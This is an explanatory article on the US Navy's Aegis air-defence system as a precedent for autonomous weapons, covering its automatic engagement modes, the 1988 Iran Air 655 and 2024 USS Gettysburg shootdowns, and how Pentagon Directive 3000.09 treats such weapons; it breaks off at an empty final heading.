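# Automatic engagement in the US Navy's Aegis system as a precedent for autonomous weapons

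## How Aegis engages a target and what its automatic modes do

Aegis is the US Navy's combined radar, computer and weapon-control system for defending ships, chiefly against aircraft and missiles. It entered service in 1983, and about 90 cruisers and destroyers carried it in 2021. In most of its settings, a sailor has to act before the ship fires a missile. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any object that meets criteria the crew has entered, unless a person stops it. Aegis is therefore one of the oldest working examples of a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself. Officials, scholars and campaigners cite it when they argue over whether armed forces should build more such weapons.

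### Why the Navy built it

The Navy designed Aegis to protect aircraft carriers from the Soviet Union. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then head of the Aegis missile defense program, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* in 2021 that Soviet warships and Backfire bombers could launch large raids of anti-ship cruise missiles that would reach a carrier and its escorts at almost the same time. Such a raid is called a saturation attack because it involves more missiles or aircraft at once than a defender can handle one by one. American ships were not ready for such attacks. Young (1992) writes in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that sailors still coordinated sensors and weapons by hand just after the Second World War. Druggan said that failed live firings in the 1960s helped convince the Navy it had to do better.

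Work on the new system began in the late 1960s. The Navy installed the first test radar aboard USS Norton Sound in 1973 and commissioned the first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, ten years later, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. Wayne Meyer, the officer who led the project, set out its design principles in a January 1973 briefing. They included reaction time, which Druggan tied directly to automation. The threat has become faster since then. Soviet bombers' missiles dived from high altitude, whereas the difficult threat today is a supersonic missile that skims the sea and stays below the radar's horizon until late in its flight.

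### From detection to launch

When a cruise missile comes over the horizon, the ship's SPY radar picks up an echo. The radar steers its beams electronically from fixed panels. It can search, follow objects and guide interceptors at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets. A computer called Command and Decision combines the echo with data from other sensors into a track, a record of one detected object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. A track is always slightly out of date because the object keeps moving while the echo returns and the computer processes it, so the system has to predict where the target will be. Druggan described an "error budget" that allows for errors in the ship's own position, the radar beam and the interceptor's flight.

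The next step is identification, which relies partly on IFF (identification friend or foe), a system of radio queries that an aircraft's transponder answers with a military or civilian code. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, gives the example of a track whose speed, height, bearing and range, together with a reply in a military code, point to an American military aircraft. A missile sends no reply, but neither does an airliner with a broken transponder, so the lack of a reply is not enough to identify a track.

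If the track looks hostile, the Weapon Control System calculates when to launch and where the interceptor should meet the target. Accounts differ on who picks the interceptor. Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy's engineering center at Dahlgren, Virginia, says that operators do. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which engineers the system, described software that pairs weapons with targets by itself in a 2021 interview with The War Zone, *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He said the software weighs, for instance, whether to fire a long-range missile early or wait. Both accounts can be right, since the crew chooses how much of the sequence the computer runs.

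After launch, many types of interceptor need the ship to illuminate the target with a separate radar beam during the last part of the flight. A cruiser has four of these illuminators and a destroyer has three, which limits how many targets a ship can engage at once in this final phase. The newer SM-6 missile carries its own radar seeker, which loosens that limit.

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a physical switch that can block a launch regardless of software commands. Scharre (2018) explains in *Army of None* that it is operated with a key. When the key is removed or turned to red, no voltage can reach the weapons. When a sailor turns the key to green, the weapons are live.

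### Doctrine statements

Doctrine statements determine how far Command and Decision carries an engagement without a person. In Aegis, a doctrine statement is an if-then rule that the crew enters at a console, although "doctrine" in most military writing means guidance for people. Each rule specifies an action to take if a track has certain characteristics. Montgomery, drawing on a 1987 article by John Gersh, lists the characteristics a rule can use, including range, bearing and height, course and speed, whether the object is inbound, how close its path will bring it to the ship, its identity, its IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

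An invented rule, much simpler than a real one, might read:

> If a track is in the air, has no friendly or civilian identity, gives no IFF reply, is within 40 km, flies below 300 m, moves faster than 250 m/s and will pass within 2 km of the ship, engage it.

An attacking missile appears at 25 km, flying 5 m above the sea straight at the ship at 300 m/s. It gives no IFF reply and nobody has identified it. It meets every condition, so the rule applies. An airliner on the same heading flies at 10,000 m and 240 m/s and answers with a civilian code. It meets the conditions of being in the air, coming within 40 km and being on course to pass over the ship, but it fails those for height, speed and IFF reply. Any one of these failures is enough to exclude it.

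How close the airliner comes to meeting the rule depends on how the crew wrote it. A ship that expects missiles to dive from high altitude cannot limit the rule to targets below 300 m. Without that ceiling, if a tailwind takes the airliner to 260 m/s and its transponder fails, only the identity field still separates it from a target. People can get identity wrong. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes misidentified Iran Air Flight 655, and their captain then ordered the shot that destroyed it.

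A ship's crew starts writing the system's rules months before a deployment. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center when Scharre visited it, said a review board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts them from intelligence about the region and the expected missions, and the ship's captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different rules from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles behave differently. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules against real local traffic, with the firing key at red or removed, to see whether anything there would trigger a launch in peacetime.

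Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that power, but only in written orders, to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the ship's combat information center. Crews sort doctrine statements into packages. The saturation package is for an attack that would overwhelm the operators, and Galluch said he would group its rules so that one button activates them all. Scharre treats this as the captain making certain decisions in advance. He contrasts it with the Army's Patriot missile crews of 2003, who chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years before.

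### The modes

*Army of None* lists four settings for engagements. The first is manual, and the other three are types of doctrine that a captain can activate.

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do to fire | How a person can prevent the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object and supports the operators' work | Pick the track, work through the firing solution, press the button | Withhold the order, or keep the key at red |
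| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire | Withhold the order, or keep the key at red |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action before firing | Withhold that action, or keep the key at red |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at tracks that meet the active rules | Nothing more, once the rules are active and the key is green | Intervene to stop the engagement, or turn the key to red |

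A person can also abort a missile after launch. In a simulator run with Auto-Special active, Galluch had his team do this by pressing a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself a few seconds later.

Writers on autonomy classify such arrangements by the person's role in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work 2021), a paper by a former deputy secretary of defense, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person to act before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine can sense, decide and act on its own while a person supervises and can abort. Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM keep a human in the loop. Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, so Aegis in that mode is what Pentagon policy calls an operator-supervised autonomous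 weapon system.

Each setting applies to a rule covering certain tracks, rather than to the whole ship. A captain can simultaneously use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. Saying that a ship "was in Auto-Special" is therefore incomplete without specifying which tracks the rule covered.

A person's part in an Auto-Special engagement also depends on how the crew uses the key. When Galluch's team demonstrated the mode, the key stayed at red until the simulated threat was on the screen. Galluch then ordered it to green, the missile launched within what Scharre counted as a handful of heartbeats, and the tactical action officer turned the key straight back to red. Someone who turns the key after looking at the track is in effect approving that shot, while a crew that left the key at green through a long raid would be relying on supervision alone.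 Montgomery says the Navy normally writes a deliberate human break before engagement into its doctrine statements and backs it with the key, which in effect makes a supervised system semi-autonomous.

Public sources do not agree on the list of modes. P. W. Singer, a writer on military robotics, also gives four in Brookings' *In the Loop*, but his are Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In his version Automatic Special is the second-lowest level of automation: people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to carry them out. At his highest level, Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The lists may describe different generations of the software. Scharre's is the safer guide, since he watched sailors operate all four of his settings at the training center. Even so, he describes Auto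 SM only as automating "more" than Semi-Auto, which leaves the boundary between them vague. (The letters presumably refer to the Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor.)

### How many seconds there are

The case for Auto-Special is that a crew can have very little time to respond to a low missile, because the Earth's curve hides it until it is close. A radar can first see the missile at a distance of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. The factor 4.12 allows for the bending of radar waves in a normal atmosphere. With a radar 15 m up and a missile at 5 m, the distance is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 km. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in about 84 seconds, and one at 850 m/s covers it in about 30.

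The crew cannot use all of that time, because the interceptor needs some of it to reach the target. In Galluch's simulator, a manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. The table below assumes delays of 50, 25 and 5 seconds between first detection and launch, and an average interceptor speed of 900 m/s, all of which are illustrative figures.

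| Delay before launch | Interception distance, 300 m/s missile | Interception distance, 850 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | about 8 km | none: the missile has already hit |
| 25 seconds | about 13 km | about 2 km |
| 5 seconds | about 18 km | about 11 km |

A good crew can handle one subsonic missile by hand. A manual shot at the supersonic missile comes too late, and a 25-second delay leaves no time for a second shot. With a 5-second delay, the ship would still have about 12 seconds after a miss.

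The number of threats matters as much as speed. Galluch thought manual control worked well for one or two threats. But the watch is only ten or twelve people, and they can miss things when cruise missiles come in from several directions, especially as they may also be directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter. Work also says the automatic mode is meant for such attacks, and adds that the system can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

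Real conditions can lower or raise these figures. Montgomery points out that coastal clutter and a turbulent atmosphere can make a radar miss real objects or report false ones. Either error reduces the time available. However, Druggan told CSIS that ships with the Baseline 9 version of Aegis can use targeting data from other sensors to fire at missiles beyond their own horizon. A ship with this data may have far more than 30 seconds, while a ship without it is limited by its horizon.

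### What is known about automatic firing

No one disputes that Aegis can fire automatically. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists it among systems fielded for decades that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis could in theory have run fully autonomously from the first day, and that the choice has always been up to the crews and depended on how much they trust it.

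Aegis's four decades in service are a poor guide to how often ships have fired in Auto-Special, because crews' habits can leave a fleet with very little experience of that mode. Galluch, who had made several deployments to the Gulf, was comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine, as long as he had it tested and ready. He said nobody drives around with weapons doctrine active unless they expect a fight. Combat systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed took for granted that a human, the commanding officer, should make any decision to use lethal force. They also lacked confidence in the supervised mode, partly because they did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact.

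An interception in a test shows that the radar, computer and missile worked together, but not whether a sailor pressed the button. Seapower reported a live-fire test off Kauai, Hawaii, in which an Aegis ship intercepted two short-range ballistic missile targets while engaging two drones that stood in for subsonic cruise missiles. Facing four targets at once is closer to the attack Aegis was meant for than the tests reported a few years earlier. In its report for fiscal 2018, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, described results against single subsonic and high-diving supersonic targets as consistent with past performance, with harder target sets still to be tested.

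The combat record has the same problem. From October 2023, Aegis destroyers shot down missiles and drones that Yemen's Houthi movement launched over and around the Red Sea. Those engagements are evidence that the system works in combat. They are evidence about Auto-Special only if we know which doctrine was active, which tracks it covered and whether the key was already green when the threat appeared. Crews have ample time to fire manually at a slow drone, so a high number of kills does not imply automatic firing. We would need the same details before counting any interception by an Aegis ship in the 2026 war with Iran as automatic.

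There is still pressure to automate more. Calabrese, who speaks for the manufacturer, said that timelines had become so short that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and that operators would increasingly work by "command by negation", meaning that the system proceeds unless a person objects. His remark seems to conflict with the restraint that Montgomery and Galluch describe. The accounts are consistent if crews keep the human break in peacetime and expect to drop it in a major war, which is roughly how Galluch explained his saturation package.

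### Fixed rules and machine learning

The doctrine statements in these accounts are fixed rules that people write and the computer applies as written. The computer does not learn from past engagements which tracks to shoot. Calabrese described newer software that supplements the rules with advice, using algorithms that show operators probabilities or the reasoning behind a recommended choice.

According to Watermolen, by June 2025 the Navy was using machine learning at an earlier stage, to speed up radar processing and filter out environmental noise, which helps in picking out small drones. The article does not describe machine learning being used in firing decisions, but filtering can still affect what Aegis fires at. The doctrine statements have no track to act on if the filter discards a real echo as noise, and they may receive a track for a target that does not exist if it passes a false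 one.

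## Mistaken shootdowns by Aegis ships: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a Navy jet in 2024

Two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that posed no threat. On July 3, 1988, USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg destroyed a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. In each case the ship's captain decided to fire, so neither is an example of a machine choosing its target. Both still bear on the argument about automation, because each captain relied on Aegis and on other people for a picture of the sky, and that picture was wrong.

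### Seven minutes in July 1988

The fullest account of the first case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), better known as the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The Vincennes had come to the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran–Iraq War, and its crew had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend.

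At about 09:15 ship's time, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, headed for the boats and opened fire at 09:43. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas on a route over the fight. The ship's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away.

At about 09:50, the sailor responsible for identifying tracks announced a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Around the same time, the forward gun jammed, and the Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center. A minute later the crew told the regional commander that they would shoot at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first.

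The crew had been sending warnings since 09:49 on the military and international distress frequencies. Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, notes in *The Fog of War* that they sent none on the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking to controllers. Some of the calls were addressed to an "Iranian fighter", which an airline pilot would not have taken to mean himself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a critical account, the Navy later conceded that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. It came from another ship, the frigate USS Sides, 40 seconds before the launch.

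Captain Will Rogers III, who commanded the Vincennes, held fire at 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He waited until it was close to 10 miles away. He believed his defenses were less likely to hit a target inside that distance. He turned the firing key at 09:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet.

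The declassified report does not state the engagement mode for those missiles, and a censor blacked out one item in its list of the ship's active doctrine. But the Aegis tapes recorded which buttons the operators pressed. The anti-air warfare coordinator, a junior officer who had not finished qualifying for the post, repeatedly pressed the wrong ones while his console kept displaying a message to select a weapon. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key. Another operator then assigned an illuminator, obtained spoken confirmation of the order, and pressed "firing authorize" at 09:54:19. Auto-Special would have needed none of these steps after Rogers turned the key, so the crew fired the missiles by hand, on the captain's authority.

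### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Navy flew the ship's data tapes to its laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, where analysts found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly from takeoff to impact. The sailors' reports and later testimony did not match the recorded data.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, from 900 feet at detection to about 12,950 at launch | Descending in the final stage, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
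| Speed at launch | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

Mode II is a military IFF mode. Civil aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can send it too. Witnesses and data from the USS Sides agreed with the tapes on both the aircraft's altitude and its IFF code. Fogarty traced one supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling through that altitude.

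The Mode II code probably came from another aircraft. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected its track and queried it through a separate IFF unit called the remote control indicator. The unit receives replies from one area at a time, and the operator has to move that area to follow the aircraft. The supervisor left the area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that morning were bending radio waves along the surface, which carried them unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered and that the supervisor attached its reply to the airliner.

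The code appeared only briefly, and the main Aegis computer never linked it to the airliner's track, for which it recorded only code 6760. The supervisor still made the announcement over the ship's internal voice circuit, and a crew member soon labeled the track as an F-14 on the large displays.

The flight schedule could have corrected the mistake. The supervisor had a copy at his console and checked it when the track first appeared. Cox gives three reasons the supervisor found no matching flight: the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones, and the flight was late. The flight was scheduled to leave at 09:50 Iranian time, which was 09:20 on the ship's clock. It left at 09:47 by that clock, 27 minutes late, so to find the match the supervisor had to convert the time and allow for a delay nobody had told him about.

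At about 09:51 one officer, Lieutenant William Montford, who was standing behind Rogers, called out that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why sailors had reported a descent that their consoles did not show. Drawing on their advice, he blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment". He concluded that the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data to the captain's circuit, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that the aircraft was an F-14 on an attack run. The coordinator passed on ranges and heights whenever there was a gap on the circuit, and by some accounts was shouting toward the end. Fogarty also allowed that he might simply have misread his display and confused range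 with height, or called out ranges that listeners took for heights.

Neither explanation accounts for why nobody caught the error. Rogers was watching the gunboats on his display and relied on a senior officer beside him for information about aircraft. That officer could have read the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and said he knew those people to be reliable.

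Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, poorly explains most of what happened aboard the Vincennes. The crew did accept one stray reading, the Mode II code, too readily. But on the aircraft's altitude, they believed a colleague over the machine's correct reading.

Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, is a better example of misplaced trust in Aegis. He saw a slow, climbing aircraft with no radar emissions and judged that it was not a threat. When Rogers announced that he would shoot, Carlson started to doubt himself, and he did not pass on his assessment. He told the U.S. Naval Institute he had thought that Rogers, with an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, "must know something I don't know".

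It is uncertain how much the false report of a descent mattered, and Fogarty's superiors disagreed about it. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, reasoning that Rogers already faced an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield that was approaching his ship during a battle and ignoring warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner.

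### The design of the displays

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, but his own findings show that parts of the design made the crew's errors easier to make and harder to notice.

The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. The crew had to read altitude as a number on a smaller console display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. After he and the defense secretary tried to follow a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, Crowe recommended adding altitude to the large screens, perhaps with a plain label for ascending or descending. Fogarty also wanted the Navy to find a way to make the IFF unit's listening area follow the selected track, which would have removed the probable source of the false code.

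The reuse of track numbers is a more disputed explanation. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and the Sides numbered it 4131. The ships' computers exchanged data, matched both numbers to the same aircraft, and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then assigned to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the answer described the Navy jet, not the airliner. In a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the system data with the witnesses' recollections and sided with Rogers. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought.

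Some of the record supports her. The investigation's timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes selected track 4474 for five seconds at about 09:52, when its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that crew members later attributed to the airliner. Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred, but his finding was about two aircraft sharing the number 4131. It does not rule out that someone asked about the old number.

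The timing is harder to explain. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Fogarty estimated that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 09:53:45, and by then 4474 had disappeared or was just disappearing. The second aircraft may have first suggested a descent, but it can hardly have supplied the readings that the coordinator continued to call out. The U.S. Naval Institute also objects that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before the number reappeared on his screens, but this objection is weaker because he then held his fire and decided again later.

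### Disputes over the official account

In August 1988 the Pentagon released a 53-page unclassified version of the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crowe went further and held Iran principally responsible, because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it.

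Critics focused on what the Vincennes did before the airliner took off. The public version did not mention that the ship had entered Iranian territorial waters, but the fuller text, declassified later, says so plainly. In July 1992 *Newsweek* ran a cover story called "Sea of Lies". Crowe, by then retired, told a congressional committee that the magazine's charges of a cover-up were false, but he conceded that the Aegis tapes showed the ship in Iranian waters. He also revealed that the gunboats had turned toward the Vincennes at 09:42. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that this was a minute after Rogers received permission to fire on them. It argues that he created much of his own time pressure by racing toward the boats for half an hour. Rogers continued to deny that he had entered Iranian waters.

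These facts weaken the claim that Rogers had to decide in a few minutes. They do not establish Iran's claim that he knew he was shooting at an airliner. About 25 minutes after the missiles hit, the Vincennes was still reporting that it had shot down an F-14, which suggests that he did not know.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court could rule on who was at fault. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

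### Would an automatic rule have held fire?

There is little evidence in the record that Aegis caused the shootdown of Iran Air 655. The system measured the airliner's height and speed correctly and read its civilian code correctly, and the crew made the decision to fire. As Crowe noted, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

It is more plausible that this was a human error which automation would have prevented, though that depends on the rule the computer was applying. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from his own command system, he "might not have engaged". That supports a captain reading better data rather than automatic firing, and Carlson reached the right judgment that way on a less advanced ship.

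The invented rule for sea-skimming missiles in the previous section would have spared Flight 655, for the same reasons as the airliner in that example. One real rule from the Vincennes is partly legible in the declassified report. It labeled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 55,000 feet or more and at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, so it could not have applied to the airliner either. (It only assigned identities and did not fire.)

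A rule for automatically engaging attacking aircraft would have been more dangerous. If Aegis had been set to engage any track with a hostile identity that closed to within 10 miles without a friendly military code, the airliner would have met every condition. A standing order required ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and the crew had then changed the airliner's label to F-14, so the computer would have relied on the crew's mistaken identification.

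Exempting civilian codes would have solved this, but the Navy had reasons not to. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used the civilian mode, and Fogarty considered Mode III the least reliable of all. But Flight 655 flew the route twice a week, so if the crew had tested the rule against local traffic, as Aegis crews now do, they would probably have found that it applied to airliners.

We cannot know which firing rules the Vincennes had available, or whether Captain Rogers would have activated one beneath a civil air route. The evidence best supports a joint failure of the system and the people using it. The system had the right data but displayed it badly, one of its IFF units produced a misleading reading, and the crew passed errors to Rogers, who had left himself little time to check them.

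### USS Gettysburg in 2024

The second shootdown happened early on December 22, 2024, while the Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman against Houthi missiles and drones. The cruiser fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

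The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Press accounts of it do not name the Aegis mode, but they do show that the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, was responsible for the shot. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the finding that his decision to engage was "neither responsible nor prudent". Another captain replaced him about a month after the incident, and the Navy has not said what punishments it imposed.

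This time the system's own data was poor. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's IFF equipment had been faulty on and off for weeks, sometimes displaying old replies or failing to match replies to radar tracks. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been dropping out. A helicopter landing had forced the crew to reduce the radar's coverage until shortly before the launch, and the radar on the carrier's surveillance plane was faulty too.

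The watch team did not know that the IFF system was not working. Air Force Times reports that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shift change was under way and that the watch team had not understood the plan for the jets' return. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

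U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes the human causes, namely too little joint training and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But investigators also criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A Navy official told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

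Automation bias explains more of the 2024 shootdown than of the one in 1988. The Vincennes's officers ignored accurate data on their consoles, while the Gettysburg's crew trusted failing equipment and treated the absence of a friendly signal as evidence that the jet was not friendly. An automatic rule based on the IFF reply and the assigned identity would have used the same bad data. A minimum speed might have excluded jets slowing to land, but the Gettysburg could not have set one if its rule also had to catch slow Houthi drones.

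## What Pentagon policy exempts, 2012 to 2026

Aegis had been in service for 29 years before the Pentagon wrote a general policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. The Department of Defense issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on January 25, 2023. Both versions exempt certain defensive weapons from a review by top Pentagon officials, and Aegis in Auto-Special very probably qualifies. The exemption covers only that review, so an exempt weapon still has to meet the directive's rules on human judgment, testing, controls and law.

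Neither version of the directive bans autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have claimed otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Neither requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, notes that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't use it either. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

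### Rules for every autonomous weapon

Under the directive, designers must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. With Auto-Special, the crew exercises most of its judgment before the attack, when it writes, tests and activates its doctrine statements.

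The armed services must test a weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, and test again after later changes. Under the 2012 wording, these measures had to "ensure" that the weapon worked as expected. The 2023 wording requires "sufficient confidence" that it will. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this a softer requirement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He also notes that another requirement became stricter. A weapon must now complete its engagements within an area, as well as a time, that fits its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

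The directive requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, clear feedback on the state of the system, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These rules bear directly on the two mistaken shootdowns, though the directive applied only to the second. The Vincennes's large screens in 1988 could not show whether an aircraft was climbing, and the Gettysburg's watch team in 2024 did not know that its IFF system was failing. The directive also counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as failures of a weapon system, so a service cannot meet its duty to minimize failures by showing that the computer worked as designed.

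Finally, when a service buys or modifies such a weapon, it must review the weapon's legality under domestic and international law, especially the law of war. It must also certify that operators have had the right training. All these requirements apply to Aegis whether or not the exemption does.

### What the senior review adds

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

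Many of these officials' checks repeat the general rules, such as confirming that the design leaves room for human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Two go further. Before development, the officials verify that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as an airliner near a battle. Before fielding, they verify that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. For exempt weapons, the general rules cover the risk to bystanders only through the broad duty to minimize failures, and they require a reprogramming test only if the weapon uses AI.

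CSIS calls the review "incredibly rigorous", while a former official whose office rewrote the directive describes it in War on the Rocks as a simple checklist based on existing rules. Both may be right, since a short checklist can be hard to satisfy when three of the department's most senior people are reviewing the weapon. If the former official is right about the content, the exemption mainly removes a second review by people outside the service that wants the weapon.

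A weapon exempt from the senior review still goes through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process for new equipment. Since 2023, the rules for that process must require programs to document why a weapon does not need the senior review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check. The 2012 directive had no such step, so a program could in principle have moved ahead without anyone asking whether it needed the review.

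### How the exemption changed

The exemption that matters for Aegis covers supervised weapons used for defense. The 2023 revision kept its core and widened it.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Purpose | Local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same |
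| Ships and vehicles with people aboard | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |
| Bases with people in them | Static defense | Static defense, including by weapons located elsewhere on a network |
| Uncrewed ships and vehicles | No exemption | Exempt when deployed on operations, with no requirement that the defense be local or the attack time-critical |

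Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that one aim was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the directive in the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also found that the revision clarified the directive without substantially changing it. That is fair for most of the directive, but the provisions in the last three rows of the table permit things that the 2012 text did not.

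In Scharre's reading, the old wording required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as the people it defended, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new wording drops that safeguard. For example, he says the Pentagon could now put Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without the special approval that the 2012 directive would have required. He also finds it odd that a supervised weapon defending a crewed ship is exempt only for local defense against urgent or massed attacks, while one defending a drone has no such limit.

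### Whether Auto-Special qualifies

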